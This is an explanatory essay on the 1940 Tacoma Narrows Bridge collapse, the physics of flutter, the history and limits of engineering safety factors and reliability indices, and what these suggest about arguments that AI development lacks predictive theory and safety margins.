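# The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse and safety factors as a lesson for AI engineering

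## How the Tacoma Narrows Bridge failed

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge was a suspension bridge over a strait of Puget Sound, in Washington State. It opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November 1940, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, after its roadway had twisted back and forth for an hour. Engineers date the modern study of wind on bridges from the collapse. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used bridges to argue that AI developers lack the theory and safety margins of older engineering fields. They are often referring to the safety factor, which is the load a structure can bear divided by the load its designers expect it to bear. Tacoma Narrows complicates the comparison because its ample safety margin covered only the loads its designers considered, which did not include the twisting that destroyed it.

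### Design and warnings

Clark Eldridge, who drew the original design, planned to stiffen the roadway with steel trusses 25 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff, a consulting engineer from New York, replaced these with solid plate girders 8 feet deep. According to Cheruku (STRUCTURE magazine, 2018), the change cut the price from $11 million to $6.4 million.

Moisseiff's justification was the deflection theory, which other leading designers of the time also used. A heavy deck puts the cables under great tension, and that tension by itself resists the sag that traffic would cause. If the bridge's own weight already provides most of the stiffness, deep trusses add little, and the designer can size the girders mainly to resist sideways wind.

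Moisseiff took this reasoning further than anyone had before. The main span was 2,800 feet long, and its girders' depth was 1/350 of that length. It was 39 feet wide, or 1/72 of its length, a ratio with no precedent according to *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, by the state's transportation department (WSDOT). The centre span of the Golden Gate Bridge was about three and a half times as heavy.

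The bridge was still strong enough to resist a steady wind. Cheruku gives its design wind as 120 mph, while other accounts give 100 mph. The pressure of a steady wind rises with the square of its speed, so a 42 mph wind pushes sideways with about an eighth of the force of a 120 mph wind, or about a sixth of the force of a 100 mph wind. *Twin Views of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse* (Fuller, Lang and Lang, 2000) reports that engineers had tested a scale model of the bridge, but only under static loads, which are forces treated as steady, such as weight or constant wind pressure. Nobody had yet worked out a theory of how a suspension bridge behaves when the wind sets it moving.

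The bridge's deck began heaving up and down during construction. The builders fitted diagonal stays between the girders and the cables at mid-span, and hydraulic buffers at the ends of the main span. The buffers soon stopped working. After the opening, they tied the side spans to concrete blocks on land, which reduced the motion of the side spans but not of the main span. Waves there reached about 5 feet from crest to trough, and drivers saw the car ahead sink out of view and come up again. Wind speed was a poor predictor of how much the deck moved. Fuller and colleagues mention waves of several feet in winds of 3 or 4 mph and, on other days, a motionless deck in winds as high as 35 mph.

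Burt Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, studied the problem on wind-tunnel models and recommended semicircular shields to streamline the girders. The Washington Toll Bridge Authority approved them in early November 1940, less than a week before the collapse. The shields probably would not have saved the bridge. The federal board that later investigated the collapse had some evidence that streamlining would have made the deck less stable against twisting. Nobody had seen the bridge twist before 7 November, and every vibration recorded until then was vertical.

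### The morning of 7 November

The wind blew steadily at 38 mph early that morning and reached 42 mph by ten o'clock, as Frank Griggs recounts in STRUCTURE magazine (2022). Farquharson was at the bridge with cameras. The deck was rising and falling 38 times a minute in eight or nine segments between the towers, with waves about 3 feet from crest to trough.

Shortly after ten, the vertical waves changed to torsional motion, in which the deck twists about its centre line and one edge rises as the other falls. The two halves of the span tilted in opposite directions, while the point midway between them stayed still. Kenneth Arkin, the chairman of the Toll Bridge Authority, was watching through a surveyor's transit when "mid span seemed to have blown north approximately half the roadway width". The oscillation slowed to 14 cycles a minute and then to 12. Fuller and colleagues put the tilt at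 about 35 degrees each way, and Griggs put it at 45.

The rate of 12 a minute, or five seconds for each full twist, comes from Farquharson's stopwatch. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, worked out that the camera ran at 16 frames a second and that the technicians who made the video versions assumed 24. The familiar footage therefore runs 50% faster than the real motion.

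At 11:02 a 600-foot section of roadway fell into the water, and about six minutes later nearly all the rest of the main span followed. The only casualty was a dog in an abandoned car. *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Large-Amplitude Flutter in the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (2025) reconstructs the break-up with wind-tunnel tests and a computer model. In the model, loads created by the twisting break the hangers a quarter of the way along the span first. The stress there reaches 1,403 megapascals, above the tensile strength of about 1,250, while the girders could still return to their original shape.

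### Flutter and the resonance error

Two days after the collapse, the *New York Times* attributed it to resonance, which is large vibration caused by an outside force that repeats at a structure's natural frequency, like well-timed pushes on a swing. Physics textbooks repeated this explanation for decades. Engineers call what happened flutter, a vibration that the structure's own motion sustains by drawing energy from a steady flow of air. In 1991 the engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan criticized the textbooks and wrote that resonance and flutter are "fundamentally different phenomena" (quoted in *Mark Ketchum's Bridge Aerodynamics Page*).

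The difference shows in the equations. For a deck that an outside force pushes rhythmically,

α″ + bα′ + ω²α = F cos Ωt

Here α is the angle of twist, t is time, and each prime marks a rate of change in time. The damping b measures how fast the motion loses energy, ω is the deck's natural frequency, and F and Ω are the strength and frequency of the push. If b is positive, the motion settles at a fixed size. That size is large only if Ω is close to ω, and even when the two are equal, it levels off at F/(bω).

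For a self-excited deck the right-hand side has no rhythm of its own:

α″ + bα′ + ω²α = a(U)α′

The wind now pushes the deck in proportion to the deck's own velocity α′, with a strength a that depends on the wind speed U. Moving that term to the left side of the equation leaves a total damping of b − a. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the solution, an oscillation whose peaks change as e^((a−b)t/2). Any twist dies out while a is smaller than b, but once a exceeds b the damping is negative, so the deck gains energy in each cycle and even the smallest twist grows. The wind doesn't have to push at the deck's natural frequency for this to happen, and a stronger wind makes the twisting grow faster.

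Some textbook writers who favoured resonance identified vortices as the source of the periodic force. Air flowing past a blunt object sheds vortices alternately from the top and the bottom, at a frequency of St × U/h, where U is the wind speed, h is the object's height and St, the Strouhal number, depends on its shape. The literature since Billah and Scanlan gives about 1 Hz (one cycle a second) for the Tacoma deck. Cheruku derives that figure from a Strouhal number of 0.11, girders 8 feet deep and a 42 mph wind, but those inputs give 0.85 Hz. The 0.85 Hz figure looks right, because Song, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, obtained a Strouhal number of 0.111 when they simulated the flow past a stationary deck. The common value for round cylinders, 0.20, would give 1.5 Hz. The deck twisted at 0.2 Hz, so all of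 these shedding frequencies are at least four times too high to match it.

Something like resonance may well explain the vertical waves that drivers knew as galloping, but it does not explain the twisting that broke the bridge. The waves had a frequency of about 0.63 Hz. In the simulation by Song and colleagues, the shed vortices locked on to a vertical vibration of the deck at 0.78 Hz, with a wavelength close to the recorded one.

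### When twisting grows

Bridge engineers express the wind's contribution through "flutter derivatives", numbers that they measure on a model of the deck in a wind tunnel. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, writes the twisting moment of the wind on each unit length of deck as a sum of terms. The one that acts on the velocity of twist is

½ρU²B² × K × A2* × (Bα′/U), with K = Bω/U

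where ρ is the density of air, B the width of the deck, ω the frequency of the twisting in radians per second, and A2* the flutter derivative for this term. Putting in K reduces it to ½ρB⁴ωA2*α′. Against it works the structure's own damping moment, 2Iζωα′. Here I is the deck's moment of inertia per unit length (its resistance to being spun), and ζ is its damping ratio, the damping as a fraction of the amount that would just prevent any swinging. The twist grows when the first is larger than the second, which is to say when

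A2* > 4Iζ/(ρB⁴)

The inequality depends on wind speed through A2*, which varies with K. For a deck like Tacoma's, with a cross-section like a wide letter H, A2* is negative in light winds and becomes positive as the wind rises. Flutter begins at the critical wind speed, where A2* passes the threshold. The strength of the steel does not appear in the inequality, so stronger steel of the same weight and stiffness would have raised the safety factor against every static load without changing the threshold for flutter.

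The engineer Allan Larsen gave the clearest explanation of why a steady wind pushes a twisting deck in the direction it is already moving. *Tacoma Bridge Failure* (Green and Unruh, 2006) sets out his explanation and then amends it. When the windward edge is rising and the deck passes level, a vortex forms on the upper side, just behind the windward girder. The low pressure inside the vortex pulls that edge further up. The vortex then drifts across the deck at about a quarter of the wind speed, while the deck reaches its limit and swings back. If the vortex is still on the windward half, it pulls up on an edge that is now falling, which takes energy out of the motion. If it has already crossed the centre line, it lifts the leeward edge, which is rising, and adds energy. When the deck passes level again, a new vortex forms on the underside and the sequence repeats with the directions reversed.

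Everything depends on the crossing time. If a vortex takes exactly one period of the twist to cross the deck, its gains and losses cancel. If it crosses faster, the deck gains energy on balance. That fixes the critical wind speed as a value of UP/B, where P is the period: Larsen's drift speeds put it between 3.6 and 4.0, in agreement with measurements. With P at 5 seconds and B at 39 feet,

- 3.6 × 39 ÷ 5 = 28 feet per second, or 19 mph
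- 4.0 × 39 ÷ 5 = 31 feet per second, or 21 mph

The wind on 7 November was about twice that speed. At 42 mph, a vortex drifting at a quarter of the wind speed takes 2.5 seconds to cross the deck, which is half the period of the deck's twisting. It would have passed the centre line almost exactly as the deck turned back, and so would have reinforced the motion throughout its crossing.

Green and Unruh argue that Larsen's assumption of a constant drift speed for the vortex probably fails when UP/B is above 5 or 6, and it was nearly 8 on the day of the collapse. In their account, the vortex grows behind the windward girder for the first quarter of the cycle and only then moves downstream, which still adds energy to the twisting. They also found a vortex in film of the collapse, where dust from the crumbling concrete shows it passing the middle of the deck in less than one period. Their simulated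 damping values have errors of up to 30 to 50 percent at some wind speeds, so the mechanism is better supported than the exact figures. Song and colleagues, using a three-dimensional simulation, place the critical value of UP/B between 3.56 and 4.

A threshold of 20 mph still looks odd for a bridge that had stood in stronger winds without twisting, and some accounts put it near 35 mph. That higher figure may come from the winds in which observers sometimes saw the deck lie still, which is not a measurement of flutter. But there are good reasons to expect the real threshold to be above the calculated one. Larsen calculated the wind speed at which the wind's work on the deck is zero, but a real deck also loses energy to friction in its joints and cables, and the wind must replace that energy before the twisting can grow. Song and colleagues also leave out this structural damping. The 2025 wind-tunnel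 study cites Larsen for the view that the bridge's true damping was higher than theorists had assumed, and Matsumoto for the view that the angle at which the wind met the deck raised the threshold.

Whether flutter persists also depends on the size of the first disturbance. In the same study's model of the full bridge, at 13.2 metres per second (about 30 mph), a starting twist of 3 degrees settles into sustained flutter, while one of 2 degrees dies away. Hu, Zhao and Ge (2022), in *Wind-Induced Instability Mechanism of Old Tacoma Narrows Bridge from Aerodynamic Work Perspective*, also find that the wind speed needed to sustain the twisting rises with its amplitude. They re-estimate the damping ratio at the time of collapse at about 0.0115. The simple equation above, with its single threshold and endless growth, describes how flutter starts but does not give one wind speed below which the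 bridge was safe.

### What set off the twisting

Flutter explains why the twisting grew, but not why it began at ten o'clock, after the deck had been moving in vertical waves for hours in much the same wind.

The 1941 federal board thought it "reasonably certain" that the first part to fail was the steel band clamping the north cable to its diagonal stays at mid-span. Fuller and colleagues describe how that would free the deck. Tight stays restrain the twisting mode in which the two halves of the span tilt in opposite directions. Once the band began to slide along the cable, by about 42 inches, the cable could lengthen on one side of the centre and shorten on the other, and the deck could move with it. Calculations by Yoneda and Hinokio (2004), in *Torsional Flutter Characteristics of Old Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, support this account. With the stays intact, a different, symmetric twisting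 mode might have appeared, and the mode seen on film seems to require broken stays.

The mathematicians Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, reject the aerodynamic explanations. They point out that other specialists have seriously criticized every one of them, and that Scanlan himself once resorted to "some fortuitous condition" to explain the switch from vertical to twisting motion. They model the bridge with no wind and no damping. In this model, small vertical waves stay vertical, but above a certain energy they become unstable, and a negligible twist can suddenly grow by taking energy from them. This happens because the cables do not respond in proportion to the load. In their view, the structure itself caused the twisting, and the wind only had to supply the vertical motion.

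The windless model is hard to reconcile with the bridge's motion on the morning of the collapse. Arioli and Gazzola calculate that twisting starts when the vertical waves reach 3.8 metres from highest to lowest point with eight still points between the towers, or 3.3 metres with nine. They take the observed waves to have been about 4 metres, but Griggs gives about 3 feet (0.9 metres), as do Fuller and colleagues. Song and colleagues added a moving airstream to the same structural equations, and the twisting grew rapidly once the vertical waves held 846 kilojoules, about a hundredth of the 82 megajoules needed in the windless model. The twisting stopped growing when they removed the wind partway through, and the deck still twisted when they kept the wind but prevented all vertical motion.

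Their simulation uses a fluid much more viscous than air. It also has no mid-span stays, so it cannot test the board's account of the slipped band. But that account is broadly compatible with flutter. The wind had probably been strong enough to drive the twisting for some time, and the stays suppressed that motion until one of them gave way.

### The board's findings and the forgotten failures

The board consisted of Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff, and it reported to the Federal Works Agency on 28 March 1941. Griggs reprints its 15 conclusions. The board found that the bridge could safely resist "all static forces", including wind, that designers usually considered, but that the usual criteria for rigidity against static forces "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces". It traced the failure to the deck's extraordinary flexibility and small capacity to absorb dynamic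 forces, and doubted that adding stays could have made up for them. It called for more research on wind, a subject that later became part of the rules for bridge design.

The board found no fault with the steel or the workmanship. It also cleared the two federal agencies involved, the Public Works Administration and the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, reasoning that the consultants' experience and reputation put the design beyond question. Eldridge, however, blamed the designers. Moisseiff, whose design fully met the accepted theory of its day, was "completely at a loss to explain the collapse". Engineers who have since studied Eldridge's version, with its 25-foot trusses, told WSDOT that it would still be standing.

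The board noted that wind had wrecked lighter and shorter suspension bridges before, but nobody had realised that the same forces could affect one of this size. Fuller and colleagues list ten suspension bridges that wind or other oscillating forces destroyed between 1818 and 1889, all with spans less than half as long as Tacoma's. John Roebling had deliberately designed the Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 to be stable in wind. But by the 1930s, the leading designers attributed the old collapses to heavy traffic and poor workmanship, and treated stiffening as a matter of traffic loads and temperature. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, reviewed this history in *Engineering News-Record*. He wrote that the bridge's movements had struck modern engineers as entirely new, but that such difficulties were old and "had simply been forgotten."

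## What safety factors cover and what they miss

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had ample reserve strength against a steady wind. Engineers express such a reserve as a safety factor or a safety margin. The safety factor is a ratio, so a girder that can bear 300 tons and should never have to bear more than 100 has a safety factor of 3. The safety margin is the difference, which for the same girder is 200 tons. Air traffic controllers use margins when they keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, but structural engineers mostly use factors.

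Each safety factor applies to a particular way of failing. A steel part may have one factor against permanent bending and another against fatigue, the gradual cracking that repeated loads cause. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists five things that engineers expect their factors to make up for:

- loads higher than they foresaw
- materials worse than they foresaw
- imperfect theory of the way the structure fails
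- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for example in design

The first two come from ordinary variation in steel, concrete, traffic and weather, which engineers can measure. The other three are mistakes or gaps in the engineers' knowledge and work. That explains why engineers calculate stresses to a hundredth of a percent and then add 50 to 100 percent for safety, a habit that *A history of the safety factors* (2011) describes as strange.

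### From one factor to several

Safety factors are about a century older than the Tacoma collapse, though people sometimes credit the collapse with introducing them. According to Stromeyer's *Factor of Safety* (1914), engineers adopted the phrase early in the nineteenth century, when iron structures were new, to reassure the people who would use them, but among themselves engineers took it to mean "measure of our ignorance".

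Railway bridge failures influenced the early safety factors. After a cast-iron bridge over the River Dee collapsed in 1847, the inquest jury feared that the hundred or so bridges of similar design were all unsafe. According to American Scientist, a royal commission then tested full-size iron girders and confirmed that repeated loading weakened them. The commission also asked leading engineers how large a safety factor should be. *1849-1850 Royal Commission bridge safety factor study* reports that one engineer answered three, another answered seven, and the commission settled on six.

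Later engineers varied the factor with the material and the load. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension. An old textbook table, *Safe Or Working Stresses For Cast Iron Wrought Iron And Steel*, lists 3 for a wrought-iron girder under steady weight, 6 for the same girder under moving loads, and 10 for cast-iron pillars exposed to sideways shocks. An older reference work, quoted in YourDictionary's *factor of safety*, mentions a committee that recommended 4 for wind stresses.

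Until 1970, according to Caltrans' *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024), American bridge designers used only "allowable stress" design, in which they divided the strength of the material by one factor and kept every calculated stress below the result. They now multiply each kind of load by a factor of its own and the strength by another. Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, give the basic rule as

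1.25D + 1.50W + 1.75L < φR

Here D is the weight of the structure, W the weight of the road surface, L the traffic load including its dynamic effect, and R the calculated strength. The resistance factor φ is 1 for steel girders and 0.9 for reinforced concrete beams. Traffic has the largest load factor because it is the hardest load to predict.

A steel girder with expected loads totaling 100 needs a strength of 147.5 if the structure accounts for 50, the road surface for 10 and traffic for 40. If the structure accounts for 25, the surface for 5 and traffic for 70, it needs 161. The overall safety factor rises from about 1.5 to 1.6 because more of the load is uncertain.

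### The same factor with different risks

A safety factor does not by itself state how likely a structure is to fail. For that, engineers need to know how much the strength R and the load S vary. Suppose that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and vary independently, with means μR and μS and standard deviations σR and σS. The structure fails if R − S is negative. That difference is also normally distributed, and the number of standard deviations between its mean and zero is the reliability index:

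β = (μR − μS)/√(σR² + σS²)

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two designs below both have a safety factor of 3.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean strength | 300 | 300 |
| Mean load | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of strength | 30 | 60 |
| Standard deviation of load | 20 | 50 |
| Reliability index β | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Probability of failure | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 190 |

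Design B is more than 350,000 times as likely to fail as design A. Its mean strength would have to rise to 533, a safety factor of 5.3, to match design A's index without reducing the variation.

The very small probability is also the less trustworthy one. Engineers often cannot tell from material test data which of several similar distributions is correct. Hansson points out that the choice makes little difference near the middle of the distribution but a large difference in the tails, where failures happen. If strength and load follow lognormal distributions with the same means and standard deviations, design A's probability of failure becomes about 18 times higher, or about 1 in 4 million, while design B's only doubles, to about 1 in 100.

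### The target in American bridge codes

American bridge designers do not normally calculate the reliability index, β. The code's writers calculate it and choose load and resistance factors that should bring every design close to a target value. The target in the code's ninth edition is 3.5, according to AISC's *Limit States* (2022), a chapter of a steel bridge handbook. The Federal Highway Administration has since approved the use of a tenth edition (Burrows 2026, *Approval of the Use of Structural Design Standards*). An index of 3.5 means a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000 over a bridge's 75-year design life. The 2010 version of the code, from the association of state highway officials, converts this to an annual probability of 2.7 in a million (AASHTO 2010).

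*Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code* (Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues, 2007) describes how researchers arrived at the factors. They picked about 200 representative bridges from plans that state highway departments had sent in. For traffic they used a survey of 9,250 trucks in Ontario, because no reliable American data existed in the 1980s. The surveyors had tried to pick out heavy trucks, so the researchers treated the sample as two weeks of traffic and extrapolated to the heaviest load in 75 years. They assumed that trucks would not get heavier and that maintenance would preserve each bridge's original strength. A flood later hit the University of Michigan office where the plans were stored, and only six sets are still available.

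The results held up fairly well when Nowak and Iatsko repeated the analysis with records of 34 million vehicles from 37 places in 18 states. They again found indices of about 3.5, although the standard traffic load was too low for short spans. But the index applies only to the failure of one member, and Aspire (2008), a bridge magazine, explains that a weakening girder can pass its load to its neighbours before it gives way. The researchers also considered only beam and slab bridges, and calculated traffic effects for spans of up to 200 feet. Tacoma's main span was 14 times as long. Above all, Φ(−β) is the probability that a load exceeds a strength, so it leaves out any failure that begins in another way.

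### Why more strength does not prevent flutter

*Flutter analysis methods for bridges stabilized with eccentric wings* (Starossek and Starossek, 2021) distinguishes flutter from the other effects of wind on a bridge. Steady wind, gusts and vortex shedding all apply forces that the structure has to withstand. Flutter is a stability problem, and whether a small motion dies out or grows does not depend on the strength of the steel.

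Suppose the wind leaves a deck twisting at 0.2 Hz with a net damping of −2%. The twist then grows as e^(0.02 × 2π × 0.2 × t), or about e^(0.025t), where t is in seconds, so it doubles every 28 seconds. A deck that is twice as strong can twist about twice as far before it breaks, so doubling the strength delays failure by about 28 seconds. Making the deck ten times as strong delays it by about a minute and a half.

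The real deck lasted longer than this, about an hour, because its twisting levelled off. Strength therefore affected how long it survived. In the 2025 computer model of the break-up, the stress in the first hangers to fail was only about 12% above their tensile strength, so stronger hangers might have held longer, perhaps until the wind dropped. The bridge would still have been unusable while it twisted.

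Starossek and Starossek also calculate the critical wind speed from the bridge's own properties. They use a damping ratio of 0.54%, the frequency of 0.233 Hz at which the twisting began, and water-tunnel measurements on a simplified model of the deck, and get 12.8 metres per second, or 29 mph. On the same data, doubling the damping would raise the critical speed to about 35 mph, and doubling the torsional stiffness to about 40 mph. Shape matters much more, since they get 84 mph for an ideally streamlined deck with the same structural properties.

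Making a bridge stronger usually makes it stiffer and heavier too, so wind is less likely to make it flutter. Eldridge's 25-foot trusses would have had this effect, although he did not propose them for that purpose.

### The margin against flutter

The main changes in bridge design after 1940 were wind-tunnel testing and a separate check for flutter. WSDOT explains that designers still use deflection theory but now also analyze aerodynamic stability. It also states that every bridge built with federal money must first go through wind-tunnel analysis, but that requirement can hardly apply to the short highway spans that make up most American bridges.

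For flutter, the counterpart of a safety factor is the critical wind speed divided by the design wind speed, the highest wind that the designers expect at the site. The ratio must exceed 1 by enough to cover errors in both speeds. At Tacoma, where the critical speed was 29 mph, the ratio was 0.29 if the design wind was 100 mph and 0.24 if it was 120 mph. Even the streamlined deck, with a critical speed of 84 mph, would have fallen short. Starossek and Starossek get a critical speed of 108 mph by adding wings to the original deck. The wings, each about 4 feet wide and mounted about 20 feet beyond the edge of the roadway, would resist twisting by adding aerodynamic damping.

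*Modern Approaches to Solution of the Wind Problems of Long Span Bridges* (Scanlan, 1976) describes how engineers find the two wind speeds. They first use weather records to estimate how strong a wind to expect during the life of the bridge. To find the critical speed, they build a model of a short slice of the deck, at between 1/25 and 1/100 of full size, and hang it on springs in a wind tunnel. They set it moving and measure how fast the motion dies out or grows at each wind speed. From these measurements they calculate the flutter derivatives, which they put into the equations of motion for the whole bridge to find the wind speed at which the total damping falls to zero. The model only has to reproduce the shape of the deck, because the calculation includes the mass and stiffness of the real bridge.

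Scanlan lists flutter as one of several wind problems. A strong enough wind can also make a deck buckle sideways and twist steadily until its stiffness can no longer hold it. In practice these two effects occur together, and engineers analyse them as one. Gusts need a further analysis because they can shake even a deck that is safe from flutter.

The flutter check also has weaknesses. Air flows differently around a small model than around a full-size bridge, because friction within the air matters more at small scale. Engineers usually argue that this makes little difference for decks with sharp edges, but in 2002 Scanlan called that assumption "mostly unverified". Predictions for Japan's Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge came within 10% of the motion measured on a 1:100 model, rather than on the bridge itself. The record of real bridges is more reassuring. Scanlan knew of many bridges that wind had disturbed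 since 1940, but of no collapse comparable to Tacoma's.

### Success and shrinking margins

Henry Petroski, an American civil engineer who wrote several books about structural failure, argued that success leads designers to reduce safety margins. When a design has always worked, the designers who inherit it no longer see what its extra material is for, so they keep trimming it until something fails.

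The suspension bridges of the 1920s and 1930s broadly fit this account. The last major failure had been in 1889, and the designers who followed Roebling made their bridges lighter and narrower. They came to see the stiffness that had kept older bridges steady in the wind as wasteful. The historian David Billington, whom WSDOT quotes, found among these designers "almost no recognition that wind created vertical movement at all". He thought a preference for the look of slender bridges had replaced Roebling's knowledge of past failures.

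But the designers were relying on deflection theory as well as a run of successes. Its calculations justified lighter decks and were sound for static loads. The designers also had a strong financial reason to use it, as the savings at Tacoma show. This better theory led designers to remove the spare stiffness because it covered only static loads, and because they had forgotten that Roebling made his bridges stiff partly to keep them stable in wind.

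Even successful bridges could be less stable than they looked. In the 1950s, wind-tunnel tests on a model of the Golden Gate Bridge's deck showed strong torsional instability, much like Tacoma's. Its owners added bracing under the deck in about 1955, but in 2002 Scanlan still described its stability in a cross wind as "only marginally acceptable". The bridge had stood since 1937, but its survival had shown very little about its margin of safety.

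Petroski's general claim is harder to judge because the evidence comes mostly from structures that failed. Designers often trim margins without causing a disaster, but few people write about those cases. The suspension bridges do show how a margin can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

Some engineers would like to drop safety factors altogether. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that because strength and load both vary, the ratio between them varies too, so no single value of it means much. On this view, the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety. Designs A and B above are a good argument for it.

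Hansson objects that many dangers have no meaningful probability. Engineers can estimate how often a familiar part will fail, but not how likely their theory is to be wrong. It is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the chance that it is itself mistaken. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

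*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, but most applications involve too much uncertainty to calculate an objective probability of failure. Engineers still need safety factors for the dangers they cannot quantify. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes a safety factor as a method for reaching a decision from incomplete data, and notes that following the method does not make the decision right.

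Engineers who write modern bridge codes already use probabilities to choose safety factors. But neither safety factors nor probability calculations would have saved the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. If Moisseiff had calculated a probability of failure, he would have based it on traffic and steady wind, and it would have been tiny. The safety factor didn't prevent the collapse either, although Hansson lists unknown ways of failing among the things safety factors are meant to cover.

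That item on the list is true of only some unknown failures. In 1849 engineers knew that repeated loading weakened iron girders but had little idea why. A high safety factor still gave some protection against this fatigue, because it kept the stress in the iron low, and iron under low stress can take more repetitions before it cracks. Extra strength could not protect against flutter in the same way.

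## The argument that AI engineering lacks theory and margins

People who contrast AI with bridges usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Bridge engineers can predict how much load a structure will bear and how much it will have to bear.
2. They can therefore state its safety margin in tons, or its safety factor as a ratio.
3. Nobody has a comparable way to predict what a trained neural network will do.
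4. So nobody can say how much margin an AI system has.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, often billions of them, which a training process adjusts until the program does well on examples. Developers choose the examples and the training process, but they do not write the rules the finished network follows. They can measure how often the network passes a test, but they cannot yet calculate this from its numbers the way an engineer calculates a girder's strength from its dimensions and steel.

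The argument is that AI engineering lacks both theory and margins, and bridge engineers have sometimes had one without the other. The royal commission of 1849 had a safety factor but little theory of why iron weakened. Moisseiff had a good theory of static loads but left no margin against flutter.

The engineers of 1849 could at least measure a girder's strength by loading it until it broke. AI developers have no agreed equivalent measure. A chatbot that refuses a thousand requests for help with a weapon may be close to granting the next one or very far from it, and the number of refusals does not show which. The claim that AI engineering lacks margins would therefore hold even if researchers had a fair amount of theory.

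### Who makes the comparison

Some critics object mainly to how AI companies release their products. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems, and *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with some of the signatories. One was Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He said that civil engineers with a new way to build a bridge "won't just build a bridge and let the public try it".

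In a 2018 essay, *Artificial intelligence — the revolution hasn't happened yet*, Michael Jordan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared AI with bridge building before civil engineering existed. Some of those early bridges fell down. Jordan wants less hype, and AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) summarises his essay as a call for a human-centred engineering discipline. On Jordan's view, AI's lack of theory is normal for a field at this stage of its growth.

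About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Better steel and inspection presumably helped too. Engineers already knew about safety factors in the 1870s, but these evidently did not make up for everything that builders failed to understand.

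Dalrymple and colleagues object that AI developers rely on testing, which can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Testing can at least provide an estimate of the failure rate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once in a million miles on average still has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of covering that distance without a failure, and it would take about three million failure-free miles to rule out such a rate with 95% confidence. Even then, the estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

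Stuart Russell, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, says in the talk *AI* (2024) that companies have picked "a technology direction about which it's impossible to make high confidence statements". He compares them to an imaginary aviation industry that breeds larger and larger birds to carry passengers and lobbies against the regulator who asks for proof that the birds are safe. Russell would rather build AI from parts that engineers understand, so that they could analyse the whole system as they do an aircraft or a nuclear power plant.

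### What high-reliability engineering requires

The most detailed version of the argument comes from Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly any intellectual work that people do. Byrnes used to be a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he describes what such projects demand:

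- The engineers know exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about.
- They know the conditions it will meet, including heat, vibration, loads and deliberate attack.
- They have models that start from the tolerances of the parts and firmly predict that the whole device will work. The models allow for broken parts, which is why the design usually needs margins and backups.
- They compare those models with simulations and laboratory tests. A test has to yield plenty of measurements, because a bare pass would not expose what the models leave out.
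- They run realistic full-scale tests where they can, check every step of construction, and investigate faults and near misses.

A bridge designer can specify in advance that the bridge must not fall, or sway more than a set amount under a given traffic load and wind. Byrnes contrasts this with an AGI that founds and runs companies by itself, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. An AGI of this kind would be valuable because it could do what nobody had thought of, so nobody could specify in advance what it should be doing on a given day.

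Byrnes still thinks AGI will need the engineering standards, but he admits that he does not know how anyone could meet them. He suggests that the specification might have to describe the system's motives instead of its actions.

### How well Tacoma fits

Most writers who make the comparison, like Byrnes, refer to bridges in general. One exception is *The Factor of Safety*, an entry in the online You On AI Field Guide. It names Tacoma, follows Petroski, and concludes that "optimization against current knowledge consumes the margin that protects against the next discovery", which fairly describes how suspension bridges lost their stiffness. The guide is less reliable on the engineering, since its companion entry on the bridge repeats the old error that resonance destroyed it.

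The Tacoma Narrows Bridge met the accepted design theory of its day, so it is a poor example of engineering without theory. Measured against Byrnes's list, the designers knew what the bridge had to do, but their theory and static tests did not cover its behaviour in moving air. Flutter was an unmodelled failure mode, meaning one that the design calculations do not represent. The closest parallel in AI would be a developer who has sound test results for a system but then uses it in a way the tests did not cover.

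*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from Boeing's 737 MAX-8 airliner. Boeing added a subsystem that had worked well in a military tanker, and told regulators that its record there was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in key ways, and nobody told the pilots. A series of fatal accidents followed, and regulators grounded the fleet.

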